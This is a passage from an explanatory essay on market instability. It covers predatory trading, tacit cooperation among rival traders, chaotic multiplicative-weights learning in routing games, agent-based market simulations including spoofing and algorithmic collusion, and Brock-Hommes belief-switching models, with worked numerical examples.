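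Traders who would otherwise prey on a forced seller rescue it instead when they have enough room to buy. With one forced seller and two other traders, this happens if each of the three holds less than half of its position limit. The two then start buying immediately, and the price rises. But traders who leave room for an emergency miss out on profits in the meantime, and Brunnermeier and Pedersen showed that they therefore won't leave enough room to rule out predation.

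A falling price can also force other traders to sell. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe a case in which whether one trader's loss brings down three others depends on what everyone expects. If everyone expects only one failure, the predators sell briefly and the other three survive. If everyone expects four, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further and all four fail. Each forecast comes true if traders expect it, so better forecasting wouldn't help them choose between the two.

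Changing the market's rules can limit a price fall more than changing the traders can. If the exchange halts trading, collects everyone's orders and carries them all out at a single price, the predator can no longer sell during the fall and buy at the bottom. In the example with two large traders, the price would then fall to $108 instead of $100 before settling at $110.

### Help between rivals

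On August 2, 2004, Citigroup sold 11 billion euros of European government bonds within minutes and, according to rival traders, bought some of them back at lower prices less than an hour later. The trades were legal, but rivals complained that Citigroup had broken an unspoken agreement not to flood the market. *Episodic Liquidity Crises* (Carlin, Lobo and Viswanathan, 2007) uses the incident to introduce a model of how such agreements hold and why they sometimes break down.

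In their model, trading quickly moves the price against the trader. When a predator and a forced seller race each other to sell, the predator therefore gains only between half and four-fifths of what the seller loses, and the rest is wasted. They can avoid this waste by cooperating if they meet repeatedly and either of them might be the next to need help. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, the predator gains everything the seller loses, so cooperating would save nothing.

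Suppose a predator gains $1 when its victim loses $2, and each of two traders has a 10% chance of being a forced seller in any round. If they agree not to prey on each other, a trader has a 9% chance of being the only one in trouble, in which case the agreement saves it $2. There is a 1% chance that both are in trouble, and then each also saves $2 because they don't race to sell. There is also a 9% chance that only the other trader is in trouble, and then the first passes up a $1 profit. On average, the agreement is worth 11 cents a round to each trader. A trader who breaks it gains $1 now but loses those 11 cents in every later round, so it will keep the agreement only if it values a dollar in the next round at 90 cents or more today. If each trader's chance of trouble is 50%, the agreement is worth 75 cents a round, and a trader will keep it if it values next round's dollar at 57 cents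 or more.

Cooperation is worthwhile for both traders only if their risks of trouble are similar. A trader with a 10% chance of trouble whose partner has a 50% chance would lose 25 cents a round by cooperating, however patient it was, because it would often spare its partner but rarely need to be spared itself.

Real forced sales vary in size, and the profit from preying on one grows with the square of its size, while the future value of the agreement to cooperate stays the same. In Carlin and colleagues' model, traders therefore help each other with sales below some size, prey on each other above it, and go back to helping afterward without punishing anyone. If sizes follow a normal distribution, the weakest agreement that can last covers sales of up to 1.37 standard deviations, and about one in six sales is larger. Traders who deal with each other in several markets have more to lose, so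 they cooperate more often, but when they stop, they stop in all of those markets at once.

This is one explanation for why markets are usually calm and occasionally seize up. Carlin and colleagues cite Pastor and Stambaugh's finding that only 14 months between 1962 and 1999 had low liquidity, meaning it was hard to trade without moving the price. That finding fits their model, but also one in which traders always prey on forced sellers and large forced sales are rare.

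The agreement steadies the price partly through the two traders' power as a small cartel, and it can harm outsiders. The traders protect each other, but an outsider who needs to sell quickly may have to pay them to avoid being preyed on. They can charge up to the full amount that predation would cost the outsider.

### What turns foresight around

A longer horizon can help. It allowed Arnold and Brunner's speculators to sell to trend followers without risk, and an agreement between rivals can last only if they care about later rounds. According to *Herd on the Street* (1990), speculators with short horizons may all study the same information instead of looking for what others have missed. But patience alone does not make traders correct a price, since Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs live forever and still ride the bubble.

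Knowledge of other agents can dampen or amplify instability. If arbitrageurs knew how many others had noticed a bubble, they could not all count on leaving before the rest, and the bubble would end sooner. But when rivals know that a trader is in trouble, they prey on it unless they have the capacity to buy. A market might therefore benefit from publishing the total amount that traders are betting against a price while keeping individual positions secret. Brunnermeier and Pedersen similarly argue that disclosing a fund's overall characteristics is safer than disclosing its specific holdings.

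Common signals help most when agents notice a problem at about the same time and have not yet taken large positions. If most agents are still unaware of the problem, a failed attempt to end the bubble strengthens it. If they have borrowed heavily, a signal to sell may force some of them to sell and lead the rest to prey on those forced sellers.

Repeated contact restrains agents only if they can recognize one another and expect to meet again. Carlin and colleagues were describing markets with a few large dealers who know each other's habits. Software could keep better records of who helped whom and notice a betrayal sooner. But an agent that trades through an anonymous account has no reputation to protect, and an agent whose owner judges it on this month's profit has little reason to give up a gain today for help next year.

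## Why learning agents may cycle or never settle

The traders in the models above know how the others behave and calculate their best response. Many programs instead make the same kind of choice every day and learn to do more of what has worked. Economists long hoped that such learning would lead a group to a Nash equilibrium without anyone having to calculate it. It does in some games, but in others, or in the same games with faster learners, it turns a small imbalance into a permanent oscillation.

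### A rule for learning from costs

In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied drivers who choose between two roads every day. This is a congestion game, meaning that an option gets worse as more agents choose it. An example is the two roads described earlier, where a trip takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every ten cars.

Suppose every driver keeps a weight for each of two roads and picks a road at random in proportion to the weights. Each evening, the driver learns how long both roads took and multiplies each road's weight by 1 − ε for every minute it took, where ε is the learning rate. If ε is 0.26, the weight of a road that took two minutes longer falls by about 45% relative to the other road's weight, because 0.74² ≈ 0.55. Computer scientists call this the multiplicative weights rule.

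Researchers judge such learning rules by regret, the agent's total cost minus the total cost of the single option that would have been best if used every time. If a driver averages 17 minutes a day but would have averaged 15 by always taking the north road, the driver's average regret is 2 minutes a day. The multiplicative weights rule is popular because its average regret goes to zero whatever the other agents do, provided the learning rate falls over time at the right speed.

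### Doubling the traffic

If x is the share of drivers on the north road today, tomorrow's share under this rule is

x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b)))

where b is the equilibrium share, here one half, and a measures how strongly the whole population reacts. It grows with the learning rate and with the number of drivers, because moving 1% of a larger population changes the travel times more. With 100 drivers and a learning rate of 0.26, a is about 6. With 200 drivers who learn in exactly the same way, it is about 12.

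Near equilibrium, tomorrow's gap between x and b is today's gap multiplied by 1 − ab(1 − b). The gap shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires a to be less than 2/(b(1 − b)). For two equal roads the limit is 8, or about 133 drivers. Starting with 60% of drivers on the north road, the formula gives these shares:

| Day | 100 drivers (a = 6) | 200 drivers (a = 12) |
|---|---|---|
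| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 45% | 31% |
| 3 | 52% | 81% |
| 4 | 49% | 9% |
| 5 | 51% | 93% |
| 6 | 50% | 7% |

With 100 drivers the multiplier is −0.5, so each day's overshoot is half the previous day's. With 200 it is −2, and the overshoot grows until almost everyone is on the same road. From then on, each road's share of drivers alternates between about 7% and 93%. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, on equal roads, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle of this kind once *a* exceeds 8.

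The north road still carries half the drivers on average. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the long-run average share equals b however large a is, so anyone who looked only at monthly averages would conclude that the drivers had found the equilibrium, and would miss that their trips take longer. With 200 drivers, the crowded road takes 28.6 minutes and the nearly empty one 11.4, so each road averages 20 minutes, as it would at equilibrium. But 93% of the drivers are on the crowded road each day, so the average trip takes 27.4 minutes instead of 20.

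A driver who had picked one road at the start and never learned anything would have averaged 20. The regret of the learners is 7.4 minutes a day, and it does not shrink, because their learning rate doesn't. In general, if delays are proportional to traffic, the average delay divided by the delay at equilibrium is

1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b))

where Var(x) is the variance of the share over time. On equal roads this ratio approaches 2 as the population grows, which is as bad as sending everyone down the same road every day.

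### Chaos on unequal roads

If one road slows down more per car than the other, rising traffic first produces a two-day cycle, then longer cycles, and then chaos. Suppose the equilibrium share of the north road is 40% and a is 35. If the share starts at 20%, the formula gives daily shares of roughly 20%, 99.6%, 0%, 22%, 99.3%, 0%, 15%, 99.9%, 0%, 54%, 1% and 100%. The traffic seems to follow a three-day pattern for nine days, and then the pattern breaks. Even over these twelve days, the average is 43%, close to the equilibrium.

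Chotibut and colleagues proved that whenever the roads are unequal, a large enough value of a produces chaos as the mathematicians Li and Yorke defined it in 1975. This means there is an infinite set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but always separate again. The proof doesn't imply that a typical path is irregular. At some levels of traffic, simulated drivers settle into a regular cycle lasting several days.

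Learning rules other than multiplicative weights also show this behavior. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to a family of rules under which agents choose the mix of options that would have had the lowest cost so far, with a penalty for relying too heavily on one option. The penalty determines the rule, and one choice of penalty gives multiplicative weights. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) extends the result to a penalty that the 2021 proof left out and to projected gradient descent, in which agents repeatedly step in the direction that lowers their cost fastest.

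Bielawski and colleagues found that, with some penalties, the same game can have both a stable equilibrium and chaos. The drivers converge from some starting shares but never settle from others. A system that recovers from a small disturbance may therefore still be unsafe.

The drivers so far have all been identical, but traffic can also become chaotic when they differ. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) lets drivers vary in both learning rate and initial preference. In one example, half the drivers learn three times as fast as the other half. They converge when both groups learn slowly, but as both learning rates rise in proportion, the traffic starts to swing and then becomes chaotic. A simulation with 999 types of driver was also chaotic. The average share of drivers and the average travel time on each road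 still matched the equilibrium, although the averages for a single type of driver often didn't.

The 2025 proof of chaos requires every type to learn fast enough, so it does not show that a few fast learners can destabilize a slow population. Near equilibrium, stability depends on roughly the average learning speed, which slow learners reduce.

### What steadies the drivers

In a congestion game, agents that move one at a time eventually settle, because a single quantity, called the potential, falls whenever one of them switches to a better option. If 60 drivers are on the north road and 40 on the south, each of the first ten to leave the north road gets a trip at least as fast as before, and after that nobody gains by moving. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, describe this convergence as common knowledge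 in the field. Agents that move at the same time may not settle, because each is reacting to a gap that the others are also closing.

Moving in smaller groups helps for the same reason. If a random half of the 200 drivers updated their weights each day, the multiplier near equilibrium would be −0.5 instead of −2, and small gaps would shrink toward zero. Learning more slowly has the same effect. Bielawski and colleagues proved in 2025 that even a mixed population converges if everyone's learning rate is low enough. With 200 drivers, a rate below about 0.18 would be low enough.

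How low the learning rate must be depends on the number of agents, however. In the example, the highest safe rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of agents. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* makes this its main objection to the classical convergence results, which scale the learning rate down by the worst possible congestion. With that scaling, agents in a large network hardly react to a given delay. A designer who controls all the agents may accept this, but an owner who wants their agent to avoid today's traffic jam has little reason to choose one that learns so slowly.

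A small change to the learning rule can also determine whether agents settle. Palaiopanos and colleagues compared two versions that textbooks treat as nearly interchangeable. The first multiplies a weight by (1 − ε) raised to the power of the cost, and the second multiplies it by 1 − ε × cost. The second version converges to equilibrium in every congestion game, with any number of agents and a constant learning rate, as long as agents start by giving every option some chance. The first can cycle forever, even with just two drivers and two equal roads, if the learning rate is extremely high. But the second version works only if ε × cost stays below 1. On the roads with 200 drivers, where a trip can take 30 minutes, ε would have to be below 0.033, so agents using this version must also learn slowly when costs are high.

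A learning rate that shrinks over time removes the need to guess the right value in advance, but it can take a long time to work. For two options, a run of T days, a largest possible loss of M and a learning rate of 1/√T, the standard guarantee is an average regret below about 0.83(M + 1)/√T. If the worst trip takes 30 minutes, reducing the guaranteed regret to one minute takes about 670 days. That rises to 172 years if the worst trip takes five hours. Drivers may do better than the guarantee. But Chotibut and colleagues also showed that the chaos never ends if the population grows fast enough to offset the falling learning rate, and growth in proportion to the square root of time is fast enough.

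Forgetting has a more mixed effect. *Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) models drivers who give recent days more weight than earlier ones. In the chaotic example above, with b at 40% and a at 35, drivers who discount their past experience by half each day end up in a regular two-day cycle. Chaos remains possible if the roads differ too much for a given rate of forgetting.

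Nearly everyone changes roads every day in the regular cycle, so it is no calmer for drivers than the irregular pattern. By the cost formula, delays are about 2.1 times their equilibrium level, compared with about 1.8 times over the twelve irregular days. Forgetting also makes the equilibrium less stable. On equal roads, drivers who discount the past by half begin to cycle when a passes 6, while those with perfect memory remain stable up to 8. Forgetting makes the deviations predictable here, but it does not dampen them if "dampen" means making them smaller.

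### Games without a potential

Besides overshooting, learners can fail to settle because each keeps adapting to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices the opponent favoring rock shifts toward paper, the opponent shifts toward scissors, the first player shifts toward rock, and so on. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces this line of research to Lloyd Shapley's example of a similar game with three options per player. Players who always respond to how often their opponent has chosen each option repeat a six-step cycle in this game and never reach its only equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), proofs that learning converges mostly concern games with special structure, such as potential games and two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

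Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with no special structure, drawing the payoffs at random and keeping them fixed while the players learned. Each player scored every action by what it would have earned in past rounds, gave older rounds less weight, and chose high-scoring actions more often. In games with three players and 20 actions each, some runs settled, some cycled and some were chaotic. In the most chaotic runs, the probability of a player choosing a given action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰. Other runs looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled.

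For games with many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated which combinations of memory and responsiveness reliably lead players to a single resting point. The range of these combinations shrinks toward nothing as the number of players grows. This result holds in the limit where players adjust in very small steps, so slow learning, which lets the drivers settle, is not enough for these players. Forgetting helps if it is strong enough relative to how sharply players respond to differences in score.

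It is hard to judge how much this means for real markets or networks, because real payoffs aren't random. A million drivers choosing between two roads, for example, are playing a far simpler game than one in which each player's payoff depends in its own arbitrary way on what every other player does.

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that for some games no learning process of a very general kind converges. The process must be continuous and deterministic, and it must keep players at an equilibrium once they reach it, but it may use everything about the game, including the other players' payoffs. Convergence here means that some quantity keeps falling until players reach an equilibrium, as the potential can in a congestion game.

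The counterexample is a two-player game with three options for each player, whose equilibria form a closed loop. If such a quantity existed, the process would steadily squeeze the space of all possible strategies into a thin band around the loop. This is impossible because the band has a hole in the middle, the original space has none, and no continuous process of this kind can create one.

This definition of convergence is demanding. Milionis and colleagues describe a process that fails to meet it even though every path ends at an equilibrium, because tiny disturbances could carry the players along the loop and back to where they began. Games with loops of equilibria are also rare. For almost all games, Milionis and colleagues give a process that does converge, by heading straight for one equilibrium. However, this requires finding that equilibrium first, and no known method does so quickly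 in every large game. Random jumps would also get close to an equilibrium eventually, but the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the game.

An older theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, which Milionis and colleagues discuss, may matter more in practice. It applies when players know only their own payoffs, as competing programs usually would. In that case, learning can fail to reach the equilibrium even in games that have only one.

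Some equilibria are also easier to learn than others. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a proof that, under the family of learning rules Bielawski and colleagues studied in 2021, an equilibrium can be stable and attract learners only if every player has a definite choice and would lose by changing it. On the roads with 100 drivers, the same 50 drivers would always go north and the other 50 would always go south. If every driver instead flips a coin each morning, the average traffic is the same, but individual learners will not settle into that pattern.

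Learners who never settle can do better than they would at any equilibrium, as in a small three-player game that Chotibut and colleagues mention. The drivers are worse off for not settling only because their equilibrium is the best possible split.

### How far real agents resemble these learners

Researchers have tried multiplicative weights and related algorithms on real allocation problems. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices choose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant for agents that see only the results of their own choices failed to settle, and both did worse than taking whichever network looked best. The simulation study mainly attributed this to slow stabilization, so it is better evidence that the guarantees take too long to apply than that chaos occurs in practice. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order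 Nash Equilibria* also lists automated bidding in auctions among the settings where simple learning rules can go from convergence to cycles or chaos.

Bielawski and colleagues (2022) note that human players in experiments often respond to small differences in past payoffs much more sharply than the convergence proofs allow.

The drivers in these models differ from many real agents in two ways that make instability more likely. They all update at the same time using the same information, whereas real agents often act at different times. They also don't account for other drivers. Each one treats travel times as properties of the roads, and would keep alternating between routes indefinitely without detecting that the others do the same.

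An agent that recognized the two-day cycle would have good reason to break it. Suppose there are 200 drivers and one of them foresees that 186 will take the north road tomorrow. That driver can take the south road and arrive in 11.5 minutes instead of 28.6. Each driver who does this makes the swing a little smaller, and up to 86 of the 186 could switch before the south road became as slow as the north. A language-model agent might do this, since it can read a record of past traffic and reason about what caused it. But identical copies of one model might all switch together, like the 60 drivers in the earlier example.

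## Simulated markets in which programs learn against one another

Theorists usually keep models of learning solvable by making the agents alike or giving them few options. A simulation doesn't have to be solved, so a researcher can put many different kinds of traders in one market, let them learn while they trade, and rerun the market with one feature changed. Researchers can't learn the effects of rules that no market has adopted from records of real markets, as Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*. But a simulation's results depend on what the researcher built in. It can show that learning traders are able to cause or prevent a crash under stated conditions, but not how common those conditions are.

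### Fast and slow learners

The classic example is the Santa Fe artificial stock market, which Arthur, Holland and colleagues used in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (1996) to test whether traders who learn from a market end up with rational expectations. *Critical Overview of Agent-Based Models for Economics* (2011) notes that it keeps to a conventional economic model, except that traders can forecast differently from one another. This makes it easier to attribute the results to learning.

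In this market, 25 traders divide their money between a bond and a share with a fluctuating dividend. Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. A rule might predict a 4% drop whenever the price has risen three times in a row and is not too high relative to the dividend. Traders use the rules that have recently been most accurate. Every so often, a genetic algorithm, a procedure modeled on natural selection, discards each trader's worst rules and creates new ones by altering and combining the rest.

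Arthur and colleagues compared a market that renewed its rules every 1,000 periods on average with one that did so every 250, running each 25 times for 250,000 periods. With slow renewal, the price converged to its rational-expectations level, and rules based on price trends died out because they didn't help. With faster renewal, trend rules spread for about 150,000 periods and then persisted, and the market had temporary bubbles and crashes.

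The cause was positive feedback among the rules. If several traders happen to have a rule that predicts further rises after a rise, they buy when the price goes up, and their buying makes the rule more accurate. When rules are renewed slowly, most other traders' forecasts are close to rational expectations, and their trades make the rule inaccurate before it can spread.

| Median over 25 runs | Slow renewal | Faster renewal |
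|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
| Excess kurtosis of returns | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Trading volume | 2,461 | 7,784 |

Faster learning tripled the volume of trading but hardly changed the typical size of returns. Extreme returns became more common, which raised excess kurtosis (zero for a bell curve), and turbulent periods clustered. Faster learning therefore amplified instability, but the amplification was far milder than among the 200 drivers who ended up swinging between two roads.

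Arthur and colleagues doubted that a cleverer trader would calm the market. They argued that any method of exploiting the others' forecasts would have to use the same market information, and that the existing learners would soon find something close to it. They also removed some successful traders and put them back much later with their old rules. These traders did worse than average because the market had changed. This shows that a fixed strategy can become outdated, but the experiment didn't test a trader who can work out why the others are buying.

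### Money moving between strategies

Wealth gives a trader no extra influence on prices in the Santa Fe market, so it can't test Friedman's claim that destabilizing traders lose their money and therefore their influence. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated this kind of selection by treating strategies as species and the money in each as its population. Its value investors are fundamentalists, who buy when the price is below their estimate of value, and they trade with trend followers and noise traders.

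Scholl and colleagues measured each strategy's return under many fixed divisions of wealth. Near the point where all three strategies earn the same, raising the trend followers' share of wealth by one percentage point lowers their own annual return by about 0.19 points and raises the value investors' by about 0.22 points. Each strategy there does worse as it grows and better as the others grow, because too much money in one strategy creates mispricing that the others can exploit. Where value investors hold 55% of the wealth, trend followers still gain when value investors grow, but value investors lose when trend followers grow, as with predator and prey.

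When Scholl and colleagues let profits accumulate, the division of wealth moved on average toward a point where every strategy earned about 2.05% a year, barely more than the 2% from holding the share. That supports Friedman, but in individual runs the division of wealth was often more than 20% away from that point after 200 simulated years.

The reason is that luck makes skill hard to detect. Investors often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. It takes about (2/ΔS)² years to be reasonably sure that one strategy has a higher ratio than another, where ΔS is the difference between their annual ratios. That is 400 years for a difference of 0.1 and four years for a difference of 1. Shifting money more strongly toward strategies with high past returns didn't noticeably speed up the approach to balance, because the returns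 were just as noisy.

Shifts in wealth among the three strategies also destabilize the market. In one 200-year run, the strategies' wealth explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. Volatility rose with the trend followers' wealth and fell with the value investors'. It was highest when value investors had just suffered large losses and trend followers were still rich. The model lets value investors borrow much more than the others, which may be why their losses were so sudden. As in Shleifer and Vishny's model, the traders who steady the price had the least money when they were most needed.

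The strategies in this model never change, and Scholl and colleagues leave open whether new ones would calm the market. In *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026), Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues let traders learn their strategies by reinforcement learning. The traders share one neural network but differ in patience, attitude to risk and quality of information. Patient traders learned to wait for a good price, while impatient ones learned to accept a worse price to trade immediately, so each group provided what the other wanted.

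Making all the traders identical raised excess kurtosis from 8.7 to 12.9, compared with 7.8 in the real Japanese data the model was meant to match. Making only their attitudes to risk identical reduced their total utility, the model's measure of satisfaction, by 17%. These results support the worry about markets full of similar agents. But the simulation penalized traders when the price stayed away from fundamental value, giving them an incentive to correct it that real traders lack. Such incentives can have a large effect, as in *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a simulated market of language-model firms, where training one firm to stabilize the market raised the survival rate from 21% to 87%.

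### Manipulators and traders who adapt

Traders who learn from one another's orders can be misled by spoofing, which means placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand. Wang and colleagues studied spoofing in simulated markets with 28 or 65 ordinary traders, who could choose strategies that learn from other traders' orders or simpler ones that ignore them. The researchers recorded what each strategy earned against various mixtures of the others, then looked for mixtures that were approximately Nash equilibria.

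Wang and colleagues simulated markets with and without a manipulator. Learners were present in most of the markets without one, and they generally brought prices closer to fundamental value and increased the traders' total gains. Adding a manipulator misled the learners and distorted the price. Traders who ignored the orders gained slightly, but much less than the learners lost.

Wang and colleagues then let the traders choose their strategies again. Some stopped learning, but in most markets enough continued for spoofing to keep working. In a 28-trader market where the asset's value changed little, the share of learners fell from about 90% to 78%, and total gains fell by less than 1%. In one possible outcome for a 65-trader market with large changes in value, everyone stopped learning and total gains were 7% lower than without the manipulator.

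When the exchange hid part of the list of waiting orders, the manipulator had less influence, but honest traders also learned less. On balance, hiding orders was worthwhile in markets where value changed moderately. Trying to uncover the hidden orders took more effort and risk than it was worth to the manipulator. Learners could also protect themselves by ignoring some of the orders or adjusting their own prices to allow for errors. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity*, found that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets.

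Monitors face a harder task than traders do. Honest traders constantly cancel orders, as manipulators do, so a monitor has to establish intent, and a manipulator can change its behavior to avoid detection. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that learning algorithms can come to manipulate a market unintentionally, in which case there would be no intent to establish.

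In Wang and colleagues' simulated markets, some lasting harm remained after manipulators and traders adapted to each other, though it was usually small. Their method can't rule out endless cycles, because it covers only mixtures of strategies at which everyone stops switching. Real manipulators and traders might keep changing in response to each other, like the learning programs that never settle.

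### Restraint that keeps prices wrong

Learning traders can also harm a market without causing price swings. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated speculators that have private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade on it. Buying heavily on good news pushes up the price they pay, so they would earn more if they all bought less. The speculators learned to hold back in this way without communicating or being told to cooperate.

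*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact benchmarks for a standard market with two such speculators. At the competitive equilibrium, each trades 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from what the market expected. If they instead maximized their joint profit, as a cartel would, each would trade 0.53 units and earn 12.5% more. If the asset were worth $10 more than expected, competing speculators would raise the price by $6.67 on average, and a cartel would raise it by $5 under the same pricing rule.

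Everyone else can then learn less about the asset's value from its price. The price also fluctuates about 16% less, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would see an improvement. These speculators earn more by holding back, so losses don't drive them out of the market.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs get stuck there. One occurs when there is little random trading, so prices reveal how heavily the speculators traded. Each program keeps a table of estimated profits for every trade size in every situation, and the situation includes how strongly the last price responded to the news. After a moderate response, small trades have paid best, so all the programs trade little and the next response is moderate too. After a strong response, large trades have paid best, so they all trade heavily for a while. This heavy trading punishes any speculator that trades too much,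 although nobody programmed it to. The punishment works only if the market also has many investors who trade on price alone and ignore news about value.

In noisier markets, the programs get stuck avoiding large purchases because they underestimate their value. Suppose a program tries a large purchase while noise traders are also buying. It pays a high price, lowers its estimate for large purchases and stops making them, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If noise traders are selling instead, the purchase does unusually well, but the program then repeats it until the estimate returns to normal. Naive traders' errors may cancel out if they are independent, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that similar learning agents may share theirs.

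Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires an agreement, which the programs never made. Tran and Yu tested whether anything enforces the restraint. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to trade more aggressively, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions.

At ordinary noise levels, the programs had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel. Yet when one program deviated, its rival did not react, and the deviating program gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Either program could have made more money by trading more, but its learning had led it to stop trying larger trades. This bias disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for trades they hadn't made. Better learning therefore restored competition, as the optimistic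 side of the dispute would predict. With little noise, the rival responded, but too weakly to make deviating unprofitable. Tran and Yu's market is simpler and lacks the price-driven investors needed for the punishment that Dou and colleagues describe, so the two results may be compatible.

More capable learners can also enforce restraint. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of neural networks to sell 100 units each over ten rounds, in a market with almost no random price movement. Selling quickly lowers the price for both. Every pair learned to sell more slowly at the start than they would at the Nash equilibrium, which lowered both sellers' costs. Koulouris and Campajola then forced one seller to begin with a larger sale, following a plan that would have left it better off if the other hadn't reacted. The other seller sped up its sales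 over the next four rounds, and in every pair the seller that deviated ended up worse off.

This restraint spreads out the selling, much as cooperation between rival traders does in Carlin and colleagues' model, so it could soften a sell-off. In other settings, the same restraint can keep prices wrong. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning bidders kept their earnings above the competitive level, particularly when the power network was congested. The study calls this an alarm bell but says its results are not conclusive.

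## Forecasting experiments and the switching of beliefs

In the Santa Fe market, faster learning helped trend-following rules spread. But the 25 traders had 2,500 rules between them, too many for anyone to calculate the tipping point. The economists William Brock and Cars Hommes reduced the choice to two rules, which makes the calculation easy. Hommes and others then paid people to forecast prices in a laboratory, to see how they choose between rules and how their choices affect the price.

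### Paying for a better forecast

Brock and Hommes (1997), in *A Rational Route to Randomness*, modeled producers who, like farmers planting a crop, must decide how much to supply one period before they sell it. If farmers expect a high price, they plant more and the price falls, so the market has negative feedback. Each season, a farmer can either assume for free that the price will be the same as last time or pay for a perfect forecast that accounts for what all the other farmers are planting.

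Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, works through an example in which the perfect forecast costs 1 per season. If nobody bought it, the swings would explode: a price 1 too high would lead to one 2.7 too low, and then to one 7.3 too high. Farmers compare what the two methods earned last season, and the share who buy the forecast is

e^(β(π₁ − C)) / (e^(β(π₁ − C)) + e^(βπ₂))

where π₁ is the profit with the perfect forecast before paying its cost C, and π₂ is the profit with the free one. The number β is the intensity of choice, which measures how strongly a difference in profit moves people from one rule to another. If β is zero, half the farmers use each method whatever it earns. If β is infinite, they all use whichever did better last season.

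In the example, the perfect forecast raises profit by 0.675 times the square of the latest price change, since that change is the error in the free forecast. The formula then gives these shares:

| Latest price change | Gain from the perfect forecast, after its cost | Share buying it if β = 0.5 | Share buying it if β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 38% | 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.33 | 46% | 16% |
| 2 | +1.70 | 70% | over 99.9% |

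When the price is steady, both methods give the same forecast, so paying for one is a waste. With β at 0.5, 38% of farmers pay anyway, which is enough to stabilize the market. Each deviation from the equilibrium price is 0.83 times the size of the one before. With β at 5, almost no one pays, and each deviation is 2.6 times the size of the one before. The market becomes unstable when β rises above about 0.78, where fewer than 31% of farmers buy the forecast at a steady price.

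Suppose β is 5 and the price starts 0.1 above equilibrium. Over the next three seasons the deviation is −0.26, 0.68 and −1.22. The free forecast has done so badly that 99.9% of farmers buy the perfect one, and the price returns to within 0.001 of equilibrium. The perfect forecast is then no longer worth buying, so farmers drop it, and seven seasons later the deviation is back above 0.1. Brock and Hommes proved that a high β can make this process chaotic, with calm and turbulent spells of irregular length.

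By the usual standard, farmers with a high β are more rational, because they are quicker to adopt whatever is most profitable. They destabilize the market because they earn nothing for keeping it stable. Farmers who buy the forecast steady the price for everyone, including those who don't buy it, so farmers stop buying it until too few buyers are left to have that effect.

This result depends on the forecast having a cost. If it were free, at least half the farmers would use it, and the market would be stable however sharply they responded to profits. The result also depends on which forecasting rules are available. Branch (2002), in *Local convergence properties of a cobweb model with rationally heterogeneous expectations*, added a third rule, a forecast that adjusts gradually to past prices. If this forecast is free and gives enough weight to past prices, it can stabilize a market that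 would be unstable with only the original two. Without random shocks, the market would also be stable if switching were infinitely sharp, because the price would land exactly on equilibrium and stay there, but even the smallest shock would start the swings again.

*Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) applied the same idea to a stock, where the feedback is positive. In one of Hommes's examples, fundamentalists pay 1 per period for research and expect the price to return to fundamental value. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the price to be 1.2 times as far from fundamental value as it was when they last saw it. With interest at 10%, trend followers can push the price away from fundamental value only if they make up more than 92% of the market. When the price is at fundamental value, they make up 88% of the market if β is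 2, so the price is stable. If β is 3, they make up 95%, so the price drifts away and settles above or below fundamental value. Once β passes about 3.3, the price no longer settles, and at higher β it becomes chaotic.

The price in this market can cycle even when research is free. In another example, fundamentalists share the market with optimists, who always expect a price above value, and pessimists, who always expect one below it. When β is high, the price cycles around value. When β is infinite, the cycle repeats every four periods and all three groups earn the same on average. Friedman expected traders like the optimists and pessimists to lose their money to the fundamentalists, but they never do in this example.

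### Six forecasters and a price

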